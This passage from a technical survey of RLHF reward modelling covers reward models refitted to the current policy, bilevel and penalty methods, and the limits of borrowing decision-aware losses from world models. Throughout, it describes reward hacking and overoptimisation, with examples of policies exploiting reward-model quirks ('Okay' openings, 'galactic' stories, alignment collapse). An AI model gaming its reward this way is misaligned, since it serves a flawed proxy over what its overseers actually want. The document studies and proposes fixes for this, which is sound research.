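Results also depend on which checkpoint is reported. Malik and colleagues report the best intermediate checkpoint of each PPO run, so a policy that improves and then deteriorates is scored at its peak. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to act as a counsellor using a reward model fitted to psychologists' preferences. The reward model's score rose throughout training, but the policy's result on an outside benchmark peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37, a decline that the best checkpoint alone would not show. Reporting only peaks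 may be one reason why the nine similar reward models in the PPO experiment seemed equally good.

Training settings can have as large an effect as the reward model. Wang and colleagues raised the Arena-Hard score from 46.6 to 50.8 with their smallest reward model by changing how they averaged the loss and by bounding the rewards. A study that uses the same settings for every reward model may partly measure how well each one suits those settings.

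Finally, some of a policy's improvement may have nothing to do with the reward. Agnihotri and Kapoor check for this by training one policy with random rewards and another with the answer key, and changing nothing else. On a standard mathematics test, the policy scored 72.2% before training. Random rewards added 0.65 points, which is within the noise, while the answer key raised the score to 76.9%. The policy trained with their reward model, which never sees the reference answers, reached 76.8%. Evaluating one checkpoint twice gave 74.85% and 73.90%. That gap is nearly as large as the spread among the nine similar reward models in the PPO experiment, although an average over nine tests should be less noisy. The correlation studies would be easier to interpret if they included the same two controls.

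### What developers do

If accuracy is an unreliable guide, developers could change the reward model's loss, but published recipes from 2025 and 2026 mostly take other approaches.

Nemotron-Cascade fitted a 72-billion-parameter reward model to 82,000 preference pairs with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, in a single pass through the data, and kept it fixed during policy training. The team dealt with the model's weaknesses by limiting where they used it. For RLHF, they used a subset of the prompts in the reward model's training data, because unfamiliar prompts often made training unstable or caused it to collapse. They also removed mathematics and competitive programming from this stage, after finding that including mathematics lowered the score on a competition test by about 2%.

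They used a KL penalty and bounded rewards only when a run became unstable, which happened mainly with small reward models. In every run, they penalized responses that mixed other languages into an answer to an English prompt by giving them the lowest score in the batch minus 10.

The later stages mostly use rewards that a program can compute, for example by checking whether an answer is correct or code passes its tests. For instructions with precise constraints, one version of the recipe combines a program's check with a reward model's score. A response that violates the constraints gets 0, and one that meets them gets 1 plus a number between 0 and 1 based on the reward model's score. A flaw in the reward model can therefore change the ranking among responses that meet the constraints, but it can't put a response that violates them above one that meets them.

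This shift is widespread. Baldo and colleagues describe checkable rewards as the standard for language models, with rubrics as the main alternative for tasks that a program can't check. A rubric is a list of criteria that a language model applies to each response. According to Agnihotri and Kapoor, DeepSeek-V4 replaced scalar reward models with a generative one that follows rubrics, and the policy itself serves as that reward model. Kimi K2 compares pairs of its own responses against rubrics, and for Kimi K3 a judge writes a rubric and ranks the candidates in a tournament. When the policy is its own judge, the reward changes as the policy learns, but this doesn't correct the judge the way new human labels on the policy's latest responses would.

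Some developers retrain the reward model as the policy improves. Malik and colleagues cite Anthropic's work from 2022 and Meta's Llama 3 from 2024 as examples. Nemotron-Cascade describes no such step. Baldo and colleagues retrained their reward model once, on examples of the behaviour that the policy had been exploiting, and found that this did not prevent reward hacking.

The main method adds penalties during training instead. Every five steps, a large language model searches 32 recent responses for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage, and writes a penalty for at most one new habit. A smaller model then checks every response against the current list, and each match lowers the reward by 0.5. In the counselling task, the share of replies that began with "Okay" rose to about 60% without penalties. In a creative-writing task, almost every story eventually contained the word "galactic".

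With penalties, the counselling policy ended at 3.80 on the outside benchmark, compared with 3.37 without them, and the writing policy at 60.5 compared with 54.8, although both received lower scores from the reward model. The method resembles decision-aware learning in that it corrects only errors that the current policy is exploiting. But it relies on another language model to recognise those errors and leaves the reward model's own loss unchanged.

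None of these recipes uses a loss that weights the reward model's errors by their effect on the policy. This includes *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, whose "decision model" is a language model that chooses among stated options. Agnihotri and Kapoor fit its two calibration parameters by maximum likelihood and then freeze them.

Reward-model training can ignore even simple information about the size of errors. Nearly half of Nemotron-Cascade's preference pairs come from HelpSteer3, whose annotators rated how much better one response was than the other on a scale from −3 to 3. The team discarded the ties, but their reported loss does not distinguish slight preferences from strong ones.

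## Training experiments: reward models fitted to the current policy

Several research groups have trained reward models to fit the current policy's responses, not only those of the policy that supplied the training data. Their methods range from reweighting the old comparisons to treating reward modelling and policy training as a single bilevel problem. The bilevel approach is, in theory, the closest to the losses for world models.

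### A linear model of a curved reward

A small example shows what such methods could gain. Suppose that only the length of a response matters. In this example $x$ stands for the length, from 0 to 4, and the true reward is

$$R(x)=4x-x^2$$

The reward rises to a peak of 4 at $x=2$ and falls back to 0 at $x=4$. The reward model is linear, so it can represent "longer is better" or "shorter is better", but not a best length.

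When the training responses are spread evenly over lengths 0 to 2, the best-fitting line has a slope of 2. This model orders every pair in its training data correctly, because longer responses are better in that range. But a policy that fully optimises it still ends at length 4, where responses are worth nothing.

Now suppose that in each round the developers label new responses, spread evenly around the policy's current mean length $m$, and refit the line. Its slope is then $4-2m$, which is also the gradient of the expected true reward with respect to $m$ if the spread stays fixed. So a model too simple to represent the reward can still give the right direction for updating the policy, as long as the fit is local. In the table, the mean length moves by a quarter of the fitted slope in each round.

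| Round | Mean length, refitted model | True reward | Mean length, frozen model | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 3.75 | 1.5 | 3.75 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 3.94 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 1.94 | 4.00 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 1.98 | 4.00 | 4 | 0 |

After two rounds the frozen model is slightly ahead, so a short experiment could miss the benefit of refitting altogether.

The steps have to be small. If the mean moved by the whole slope each time, it would jump from 1 to 3, where the refitted slope is −2, then back to 1, and keep alternating. The result also depends on which policy the KL penalty uses as its reference. A penalty on distance from the previous round's policy would produce the steps in the table. The same penalty tied to the starting policy would stop the refitted policy at 1.33, with a value of 3.56.

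Refitting can move the policy back towards shorter responses only if someone labels responses longer than 2. Every comparison between lengths below 2 favours the longer response, so no reweighting of the original data can give the reward model a negative slope.

### Reweighting the old comparisons

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to refit the reward model without new labels. Let $\pi_0$ be the policy that wrote the training responses and $\pi$ the current one. The goal is a low Bradley-Terry loss $\ell$ on pairs from $\pi$, but the labelled pairs come from $\pi_0$. Multiplying and dividing by the probability of each pair under $\pi_0$ gives

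$$\mathbb E_{\pi}\left[\ell\right]=\mathbb E_{\pi_0}\left[w\,\ell\right],\qquad w=\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)\,\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_c\mid x)\,\pi_0(y_r\mid x)}$$

The prompts and the labellers are the same in both cases, so their probabilities cancel. If the current policy is three times as likely as the old one to write the chosen response and half as likely to write the rejected one, the pair has a weight of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. The same kind of ratio appears in the policy-gradient-weighted loss for world models.

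Without the weights, the fit converges with unlimited data to the parameters with the lowest loss on $\pi_0$'s responses. If some parameters reproduce the true reward, they are also the best ones for $\pi$, and reweighting only adds variance. If the model is misspecified, the best parameters for $\pi_0$ and $\pi$ generally differ. After the first policy update, the unweighted estimate is then inconsistent for the best parameters for $\pi$, and the policy gradient computed from it is generally inconsistent too. Ackermann and colleagues prove that the weighted fit approaches the lowest loss the model class can achieve on the current policy's responses, but they do not claim that the resulting policy is optimal.

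The weights make the loss only partly decision-aware. A pair's weight depends on how often the policy would produce it, which fits the finding that only errors on the policy's likely responses matter. But the weight doesn't depend on how harmful an error is. The weights would not help, for example, with the earlier reward model that cannot distinguish a response worth 3 from one worth −9.

The weights can also become very large. If each token of two 50-token summaries is 10% more likely under the new policy, the pair's weight is $1.1^{100}$, or about 13,800. The error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight. To limit the variance, Ackermann and colleagues raise the weights to the power 0.001 in their language-model experiments, which turns 13,800 into 1.01. Even a pair that is now a billion billion times less likely has a weight of 0.96. A second adjustment flattens large weights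 further. They therefore tested only a very weak version of their derived correction on language models.

They did use the raw weights in a toy problem with a two-dimensional action, a bumpy reward surface and a reward model with only four hidden units. With a fixed reward model, the policy improved and then got worse. When the reward model was refitted after every 200,000 samples, the policy came close to the optimum by the third stage. The starting policy covered most of the action space, so there were labelled examples near every action the policy took.

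The team used an 8-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgement in the language-model experiments, both to label about 278,000 pairs and later to measure how often the trained policy beat a reference response. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and answering short chat requests. After every 100,000 policy samples, the team refitted the reward model used to train the policy and made the latest policy the new reference for the KL penalty. They compared their method with reward learning on policy, which Lang, Huang and Li proposed in 2024.

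| Win rate (%) | DPO | PPO (GRPO for 6.9B) | Reward learning on policy | One refit | Two refits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 43.7 | 62.9 | 57.1 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1 | 80.5 | 72.8 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8 | 47.3 | – | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3 | 64.9 | – | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.4 | 21.3 | 23.6 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
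| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.6 | 66.1 | 60.8 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

The gains are large on summaries but only three or four points on chat. Only the first row averages three random seeds, with standard deviations of 2.7 points for PPO and 1.7 for two refits. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and the final judgement on summaries, the win rate also rose, from 57.0% for PPO to 70.4% after two refits. Two refits increased training time on eight A100 processors from 549 to 653 minutes, a modest increase because generating responses takes far longer than fitting a reward model.

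The weights may account for only part of the gain. In a single-seed test on summaries, PPO reached 59.6% and the full method 71.7%. Keeping the original reward model and moving only the KL reference reached 67.5%, about two thirds of the improvement. The length example shows how this can happen, since a frozen model with a moving reference does well there for the first few rounds. Weakening the KL penalty also improved PPO, but not to the level of the full method.

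The remaining four points need not come from the weights either. None of the reported ablations refits the reward model with equal weights, which would show whether a freshly trained model alone stops the policy from exploiting the old one's quirks. With one refit, exponents of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%, compared with 64.4% for PPO. If the weighting produced most of the gain, one would expect its strength to affect the win rate more consistently. Longer stages between refits also gave better results, although the theory calls for a refit after every update. Ackermann and colleagues suspect that PPO's value network, which they reset at each refit, needs time to recover.

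### Adapting without new labels

Other methods use fresh responses from the policy but no fresh human labels, so they need another training signal. One version of reward learning on policy generates ten responses per prompt and groups those that mean the same thing. If one group is large enough, the method labels a response from that group as preferred and one from another group as rejected. This assumes that the policy's most common answer is its best, which is plausible for factual questions but much less so for summaries. In Ackermann and colleagues' reimplementation, the method did worse than PPO in three of four comparisons, and its results on summaries varied by almost ten points between seeds.

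Before each update, MetaRM takes a trial step that spreads out the reward model's scores for the current policy's responses, without inventing labels for them. It then computes the gradient of the ordinary preference loss on the old labelled pairs at the trial parameters, and uses it to update the original parameters. This favours parameters that fit the old preferences while still distinguishing between the new responses, but the procedure does not check that the new distinctions are correct.

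A domain-invariant reward model learns internal features that have the same distribution on labelled and unlabelled responses. This is meant to ensure that whatever predicts preferences on the labelled responses also predicts them on the unlabelled ones. It would fail in the length example, because the relation between length and reward reverses at a length of 2.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, which feeds the policy's last-layer hidden states for each response into the reward model through a small attention module. At first the score depends on the reward model's own representation of the text, but the policy's hidden states gain influence as training proceeds. After every policy update, R2M updates the attention module and the scoring head but keeps the reward model's underlying large language model frozen.

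The labels for these updates come from the reward model's own scores. For each prompt, the highest-scoring response counts as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. The loss is 0.7 times the Bradley-Terry loss on this pair plus 0.3 times an entropy term. The entropy term is computed from standardised scores, so scaling all the scores up does not change it. It is lowest when a single response's score stands out from the rest.

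The experiments used two policy-gradient algorithms, RLOO and GRPO, which gave similar results. The table shows the RLOO results. The chat column is the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers and a correction removes the advantage of longer ones.

| Reward model used with RLOO | Chat, Llama 3 8B (%) | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
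| Frozen | 28.4 | 75.3 |
| Further trained on labelled preferences beforehand | 30.5 | 67.3 |
| Scoring head updated on its own labels, no hidden states | 31.0 | 66.9 |
| Hidden states added, but no updates | 24.4 | 50.6 |
| R2M | 34.5 | 81.6 |

In the most useful control, shown in the third row, updating the reward model on its own judgments brought a small gain in chat and a clear loss on summaries, so the hidden states seem to matter. Replacing the hidden states with random noise gave 25.4% in chat. The reward model's accuracy on held-out preference labels also rose, from 72.3% to between 77% and 79%.

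That rise is surprising, because the updates added no information about what people prefer. A likely explanation is that the policy's hidden states already contain information related to quality, and that the top and bottom responses in a group are usually in the right order, so training on them teaches the new module to use that information. The same procedure would preserve a systematic error. In the length example, a reward model that still favours longer responses when the policy has reached 2.5 would label the longest response as the best, and refitting to that label would keep the slope positive. Retraining can then create harmful feedback between the reward model and the policy.

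Huang and colleagues report that R2M increases running time and memory use only slightly. But it requires access to the policy's hidden states during training, and a reward model adapted to one policy in this way can't simply score another policy's output.

### The bilevel objective

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, put the dependence between the two models into the training objective. In the notation used here, their version of RLHF is

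$$\max_r\;\mathbb E_{y_1,y_2\sim\pi_r(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)\right]\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \pi_r=\arg\max_\pi J_r(\pi)$$

Here $J_r(\pi)$ is the policy's return under the learned reward, and a labeller picks the chosen response $y_c$ from $y_1$ and $y_2$. The inner problem trains the policy, and the outer objective is the expected log-likelihood of preference labels on pairs that this policy produces.

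PARL's outer objective is a likelihood of preference labels, so the true reward enters it only through those labels. The bilevel method for world models has a similar formula, but its outer objective is the return that the trained policy earns in the real environment. Labels on new responses do add information, but a developer who simply refits the reward model each round gets the same information from them. PARL's general framework would accept a different outer objective, such as a direct measure of social welfare, if someone could supply one.

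The bilevel formulation adds a second term to the gradient. The first term fits the reward model to the current pairs, and the second accounts for how changing the reward changes which pairs the policy will produce. Chakraborty and colleagues argue that earlier methods go wrong by omitting this second term.

However, the second term also favours policies that keep producing bad responses alongside good ones. Suppose two responses are worth 2 and 0, the reference policy is uniform and the KL penalty has $\beta=1$. The optimal policy chooses the better response 88% of the time, and repeated refitting reaches this policy. The policy at the exact bilevel optimum chooses the better response only about 75% of the time. When a policy produces the same response twice, both labels are equally likely, so the log-likelihood is −0.69. The label is easier to predict when the responses differ, so the objective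 is higher for a policy that produces both. Discarding pairs of identical responses would fix this example, but near-duplicates create the same incentive.

The problem is worse without a KL penalty. An optimal policy then produces only responses that have the highest learned score for the prompt, so the two scores in every pair are equal and the outer objective is −0.69 for every reward model. In one-step RLHF, the objective can therefore differ between reward models only if a penalty or incomplete training keeps the policy away from that optimum.

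Chakraborty and colleagues tested their method on simulated robots that walk, open a door or press a button. A simulated teacher compared trajectories using the true reward and made some human-like mistakes. Averaged over five seeds, the method learned faster than PEBBLE, an earlier algorithm that also collects preferences during training, and needed up to 63% fewer samples. Favoring varied trajectories may help early in training, because comparing two nearly identical ones provides little information for training the reward model.

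The algorithm requires too much computation to be practical for language models. As in the world-model version, the second gradient term comes from the implicit function theorem and requires inverting a matrix with one entry for every pair of policy parameters. For a policy with a billion parameters, that matrix has $10^{18}$ entries. The convergence proof also assumes that the algorithm can obtain these quantities exactly.

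### Reducing it to one level

Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *SAIL*, remove the inner problem with the same substitution that produced DPO. They then maximise

$$\mathbb E_{y_1,y_2\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[-\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}\right]$$

This is the DPO objective on pairs that the policy itself generates. Its gradient has the same two terms as before, but computing it now requires only first derivatives. Ding and colleagues notice that the second term pushes the policy towards generating pairs that are as different as possible, which they describe as efficient exploration.

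The reduction leaves no separate reward model to improve. It also needs a labeller for the new pairs, and the experiments use substitutes for one. They test three versions of the method, each of which mixes a share of new data into ordinary DPO training. The table gives the best results for a half-billion-parameter model on a safety dataset, where GPT-4 compared each output with the dataset's preferred response.

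| Responses | Labels for the added data | Gain in win rate over DPO (points) | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the dataset | The policy's own implied preferences | 3.9 | 12% |
| From the policy | The policy's own implied preferences | 11.6 | 86% |
| From the policy | A separate reward model | 11.4 | 189% |

With Llama 3 8B on a general chat dataset, the win rate was 39.1% for DPO and 36.4%, 50.4% and 47.2% for the three versions, in the same order. Generating new responses clearly helped. But labels from a separate reward model did no better than the policy's own, at least by this measure, so the gain is hard to attribute to better information about preferences.

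The comparison also does not show whether the bilevel gradient term produced the results. The main baseline is DPO on a fixed dataset, and Ding and colleagues left out iterative DPO and PPO as main baselines because of the compute they require. The results are therefore good evidence for training on fresh responses but weak evidence for the bilevel term. Training could become unstable when that term's coefficient was above 0.4.

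*On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives one reason for caution about the optimisation. For policies whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, apart from normalisation, the paper can guarantee a well-behaved objective with a single peak only near the starting point, where $\beta$ times the distance from the initial parameters is below about 0.174. Adding a penalty on $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, the divergence with its arguments reversed, extends the guarantee to a larger bounded region. The guarantee then applies to the penalised objective, whose optimum lies closer to the reference policy.

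Two other papers deal with unreliable labels. *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) minimises SAIL's loss for the worst labeller within a set distance of the assumed one. In *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026) do something similar for rankings of several responses. They show that the worst ranking is the reverse of the model's own, so finding it takes one sort. Neither method uses a measure of how good the resulting policy is.

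### Penalty methods

A penalty method keeps the reward model separate and still avoids second derivatives. Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, replace the requirement that the policy be optimal with a charge for falling short. If $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters and $f$ for the outer loss, they minimise

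$$f(\phi,\pi)+\frac1w\Big(\max_{\pi'}J_\phi(\pi')-J_\phi(\pi)\Big)$$

As $w$ shrinks, any shortfall is penalised more heavily, and the solution approaches that of the original bilevel problem. The algorithm trains two policies at once, one to maximise the learned reward and the other to maximise it while also keeping $f$ low. Apart from the direct effect of $\phi$ on $f$, each update lowers the learned reward on the first policy's behaviour and raises it on the second's. The difference between the two policies shows how to change the reward to improve the trained policy on the outer objective, without computing a matrix of second derivatives.

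Earlier penalty methods for reinforcement learning, including one by Shen, Yang and Chen in 2024, nearly solved the inner problem before each change to the reward. Zeng and colleagues update everything in one loop, with larger steps for the policies than for the reward model. They add an entropy bonus to the inner problem and gradually remove it. They prove convergence to a point where the gradient is zero, which may not be the best solution. The number of samples needed grows as $\epsilon^{-10}$, where $\epsilon$ is the target for the squared gradient, so halving $\epsilon$ takes about 1,000 times as many samples. With a constant entropy bonus, the number grows as $\epsilon^{-3}$, so halving $\epsilon$ takes 8 times as many, but the algorithm then solves a slightly different problem.

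One of the two experiments uses a 10-by-10 grid, in which the reward sends an agent to a goal and the outer level decides where to put the goal. The outer objective is an explicit formula that favours a goal near the centre and a policy that tends to move down and right. This setup is a counterpart to the world-model method because the outer level measures the trained policy directly. The new algorithm converged faster than the alternatives, including one that ignored the reward's effect on the policy.

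The second experiment trained a language model to write cheerful tweets, with a rule-based sentiment score deciding each comparison. The outer objective was again the likelihood of the labels. The algorithm produced more positive tweets than either standard RLHF with a frozen reward model or alternating updates to the two models. The comparison with alternating updates is more informative because that baseline also learns from fresh labelled pairs and lacks only the extra gradient. It is direct evidence that the bilevel term can help a language policy, but both networks had just four layers. The experiment also used no entropy bonus, so the exact version of its inner problem would have the difficulty described above for optimal policies.

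## What fails in the transfer from world models to reward models

A decision-aware loss needs a measure of how much each error harms decisions. The environment provides this measure in model-based reinforcement learning, but RLHF lacks it, along with several other conditions that help such losses work. Some of these differences undermine the approach itself, while others only make it less useful or more resource-intensive.

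### No environment returns the true reward

Value-aware model learning (VAML) can compare its model's predictions with observed next states. Its value function is an estimate, but observed rewards keep correcting it. A developer with two responses and a preference label has no such outcome to check the reward model against. To weight the reward model's errors by how much true reward they lose, the developer would first have to estimate the true reward, usually from the same labels that train the reward model.

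It also takes many comparisons to measure how much better one response is than another. If the true reward gap between two responses is 1 and labellers follow the Bradley-Terry model, estimating the gap with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 500 labels on that pair. For a gap of 4, it takes about 5,700, because labellers nearly always choose the better response. In an environment with deterministic rewards, one trial of each response would reveal either gap.

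*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) measured how little information comparisons carry in a harder case than reward modeling, training world models of small puzzle games from preferences alone. It replaced the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula with the trajectory's log-likelihood under the world model. A program supplied error-free labels. In Sokoban and 2048, a million labels gave about the same accuracy as 1,000 recorded transitions. The ratio should be less extreme for a reward model, which outputs a single number instead of a whole next state, but human labels are noisier than the program's.

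This objection is weaker if the weights can be rough. Importance weighting already accounts for how often the policy produces a response, without any new labels. The harm an error does is harder to measure, but graded ratings of how much better one response is than another would give some indication, and datasets such as HelpSteer3 already contain them.

Mathematics and programming are a partial exception, because a program can check the answers. A developer could then measure a policy's true return and tune a reward model to raise it. But the same check can train the policy directly, and Baldo and colleagues note that policies can be optimised against checkable rewards for much longer than against preference models. These tasks are therefore where a decision-aware reward model is easiest to build but also least needed. It might still be useful where checks are slow, or if what it learned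 on checkable tasks transferred to other tasks.

Rubrics don't fill the gap for tasks such as counselling and creative writing. A rubric covers only what its writers thought to include. Baldo and colleagues also cite a study in which psychiatrists using the same rubric agreed poorly on how to rate language models' replies.

### No dynamics error to compound

A world model takes its own predictions as input for the next ones, so small errors can grow along a simulated trajectory. This is why the likelihood bound multiplies a world model's error by such a large factor. One-step RLHF has no horizon, so a better loss has no such factor to remove.

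Compounding error doesn't seem to explain most of the measured gains from decision-aware world models. Those gains came mainly when the models were too small or the state contained irrelevant dimensions, and long simulations were not useful even with a perfect simulator, which accumulates no error. A reward model has no irrelevant outputs to neglect, so part of VaGraM's advantage disappears in the transfer, but the advantage under limited capacity could remain. RLHF also amplifies errors in its own way, because the optimal policy depends exponentially on the scores.

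Transitions matter again when a policy holds a conversation over several turns. In one experiment by Baldo and colleagues, the counselling policy wrote up to four replies to a language model playing the patient, and the reward was the average score of those replies. The outside benchmark again rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept rising. The simulated patient is a world model, and errors in its replies can accumulate over the conversation. Methods from model-based learning might therefore apply more directly to the simulated patient than to the reward model.

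### Policies outside the chosen set

Value equivalence saves capacity by requiring a model to be accurate only for a chosen set of policies. Optimisation can then lead to a policy outside that set, for which the model need not be accurate.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, show the problem in a small world with two rooms, where an agent earns reward for staying in the inner one. The policy they trained alongside the reward model rarely left that room, so few comparisons involved the outer room, and the reward model gave some states there wrongly high scores. The original policy never exploited these errors, but some new policies trained on the frozen reward model earned almost no true reward.

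For RLHF, the natural set is all policies within some KL divergence of the reference policy, but this choice gives less freedom and less protection than it seems to. Expected reward is linear in the response probabilities, so a reward model that gives the exact expected reward for every policy in even a tiny neighbourhood of the reference must score every response correctly, up to a constant per prompt. The model gains freedom only if the developer tolerates small errors in expected reward, and the average error can be small even when the error on a rare response is large. A policy at a KL divergence of 10 nats from the reference can produce a response 76% of the time that the reference produces once in a million.

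The resemblance between MuZero's policy prior and the KL penalty has a mathematical basis. He et al. cite a result by Grill et al. that the visit counts of a search guided by such a prior approximate the solution of a regularised policy optimisation problem. But the prior's influence weakens as the search runs longer, whereas a KL penalty keeps its full strength throughout training. More importantly, MuZero's prior changes with the policy, and the new policy then collects real outcomes that correct the model in the region it has reached. A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from its reference, but if the reward model is frozen, its errors there are not corrected.

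The penalty may also be too weak to limit the distance much. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, found that policies trained on their first reward model deteriorated severely beyond a divergence of about 200. With their $\beta$ of 0.0001, the penalty at that point is only 0.02. A larger $\beta$ would have stopped the policy sooner but also limited legitimate improvement.

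### The policy shapes the reward model's training data

Retraining the reward model on the policy's latest responses should correct its errors on the kind of responses the policy now produces. World models have long been trained in a similar loop, but each action in that loop yields a real transition to learn from. In RLHF, someone has to label the new responses, and the responses the policy produces determine which errors those labels can correct.

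Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analyse this loop as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a choice and a follower responds to it. The policy, with parameters $\theta$, is the leader, and the reward model, with parameters $\phi$, is the follower. (PARL uses the opposite order.) The problem is

$$\max_\theta\;F(\theta)=\mathcal J(\theta,\phi^*(\theta))\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\phi^*(\theta)=\arg\min_\phi\mathcal L(\theta,\phi)$$

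where $\mathcal J$ is the expected learned reward minus the KL penalty, and $\mathcal L$ is the reward model's loss on responses from the current policy. The chain rule splits the gradient in two:

$$\nabla_\theta F=\nabla_\theta\mathcal J+\left(\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_\phi\mathcal J$$

The first part is the ordinary policy gradient, which treats the reward model as fixed. The second, the parameter-steering term, accounts for how changing the policy will alter the retrained reward model.

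To make this term easier to interpret, Gauthier and colleagues use influence functions, which estimate how the fitted parameters would move if one training example counted slightly more. They start with a simplified setting in which each response comes with its true utility $U(x,y)$ and the reward model minimises the squared error $\ell$. The full gradient is then an ordinary policy gradient for the effective reward

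$$\tilde r(x,y)=r_{\phi^*}(x,y)+\big\langle\bar g,\;-H^{-1}\nabla_\phi\ell(x,y;\phi^*)\big\rangle$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the reward model's loss, and $\bar g$ is the average gradient of the score over the policy's responses. The added term estimates how much the policy's average score would change if this response had more weight in retraining.

Suppose the reward model can only give every response the same score $b$. The ordinary policy gradient is then zero apart from the KL penalty. But here $\bar g=1$, $H=1$ and $\nabla_\phi\ell=b-U$, so the steering term corrects the misspecification completely by making the effective reward $b-(b-U)=U$, the true utility. The same is true of any linear reward model that has a free constant term and is fitted by least squares without regularisation, however badly it fits. But the correction needs the true utility of each response,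 and a developer who had that could train the policy on it directly.

Standard iterative RLHF leaves out the steering term, and Gauthier and colleagues call the resulting failure alignment collapse. The policy moves towards responses that the reward model overrates, and by the time retraining corrects those scores, the policy has moved to other responses for which there is little data. They also argue that retraining on the exploited responses reinforces the errors. If the labels are accurate, this seems plausible mainly when the reward model is too small to correct its scores for some responses without making its scores for others worse.

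#### Foresighted policy optimisation

Their remedy, foresighted policy optimisation (FPO), adds the steering term to the policy's objective with a weight $\gamma$, which here is not a discount factor. The exact term requires inverting $H$, so they replace $H$ with the identity matrix, use the response's own gradient instead of the average $\bar g$, and evaluate everything at the reward model's current parameters. For squared error, this "relaxed" objective is

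$$r_\phi-\gamma\,(r_\phi-U)\,\|\nabla_\phi r_\phi\|^2=(1-\kappa)\,r_\phi+\kappa\,U,\qquad\kappa=\gamma\,\|\nabla_\phi r_\phi\|^2$$

The relaxed version therefore mixes the true utility into the reward. In the paper's simplest experiment, $\kappa$ is 1.2 at the best action, so the objective there is almost entirely the true utility, and its success is unsurprising.

A "lookahead" version replaces the true utility with the change in a response's score between two successive versions of the reward model, on the reasoning that a falling score suggests the response was overrated. For comparisons, it uses the change in the score gap between the policy's response and a reference response.

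The main controlled experiment has a ten-dimensional action, a narrow peak of true utility and a reward model with two layers of 32 units. Standard training improved at first and then drifted away from the peak, while relaxed FPO converged to it. In one ablation, enlarging the layers to 256 units largely eliminated this drift. In another, enlarging the store of recent examples from 1 to 500 didn't reliably help, but keeping all past examples let standard training approach the optimum. In this experiment, a larger reward model or more retained data could provide much of the steering term's benefit.

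The theory also assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex. Gauthier and colleagues checked this at 81 points during training and found it false at every one. Even so, the simplified correction pointed in nearly the same direction as the version with the inverse matrix (average cosine similarity 0.96).

For the language-model experiment, they trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for 500 rounds with one prompt per round. The policy wrote eight candidate answers of at most 32 tokens, and they fine-tuned it on the one with the highest score, with or without the correction. They also updated the last layer of a small reward model during training. A separate model, Qwen3.5-9B, then compared the trained policies' answers to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

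| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed FPO against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Relaxed FPO against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The 63.2% overstates what a developer could expect, because relaxed FPO uses the simulated labeller to choose among candidates and standard training does not. The labeller is also a frozen copy of the starting model, and it prefers responses to which it assigns higher probability. Relaxed FPO may therefore have won partly by staying closer to the starting model. A comparison with the untrained policy would help test this, but the paper doesn't report one.

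Lookahead FPO is the fairer test, and its advantage is small. The one-sided p-value is 0.029, so a two-sided test would give about 0.057, and each method was trained only once. Lookahead FPO's estimate of whether the reward model overrated a response had the right sign for 93% of candidates, so frequent sign errors probably didn't limit the gain. All three policies scored about 49% on a general knowledge benchmark. The experiment compares only the finished policies, so it doesn't show whether standard training collapsed.

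#### Whether fresh labels are enough

Wolf and colleagues found that ordinary retraining can work quite well. They ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter model in place of human labellers. Each round added labels for 1,000 instructions. The gap between the learned reward and the simulated true reward narrowed with each round, although the gains levelled off after three rounds and some overoptimisation remained.

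Wolf and colleagues got the best results by training a new reward model on all the labels collected so far and restarting the policy from its original checkpoint, so that it didn't carry earlier exploits into the next round. When they continued from the latest policy, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average true reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. They attribute this to the policy's loss of randomness. New labels thus repaired the reward model more easily than the policy that had exploited it. The benefit of pooling all the data agrees with the ablation by Gauthier and colleagues.

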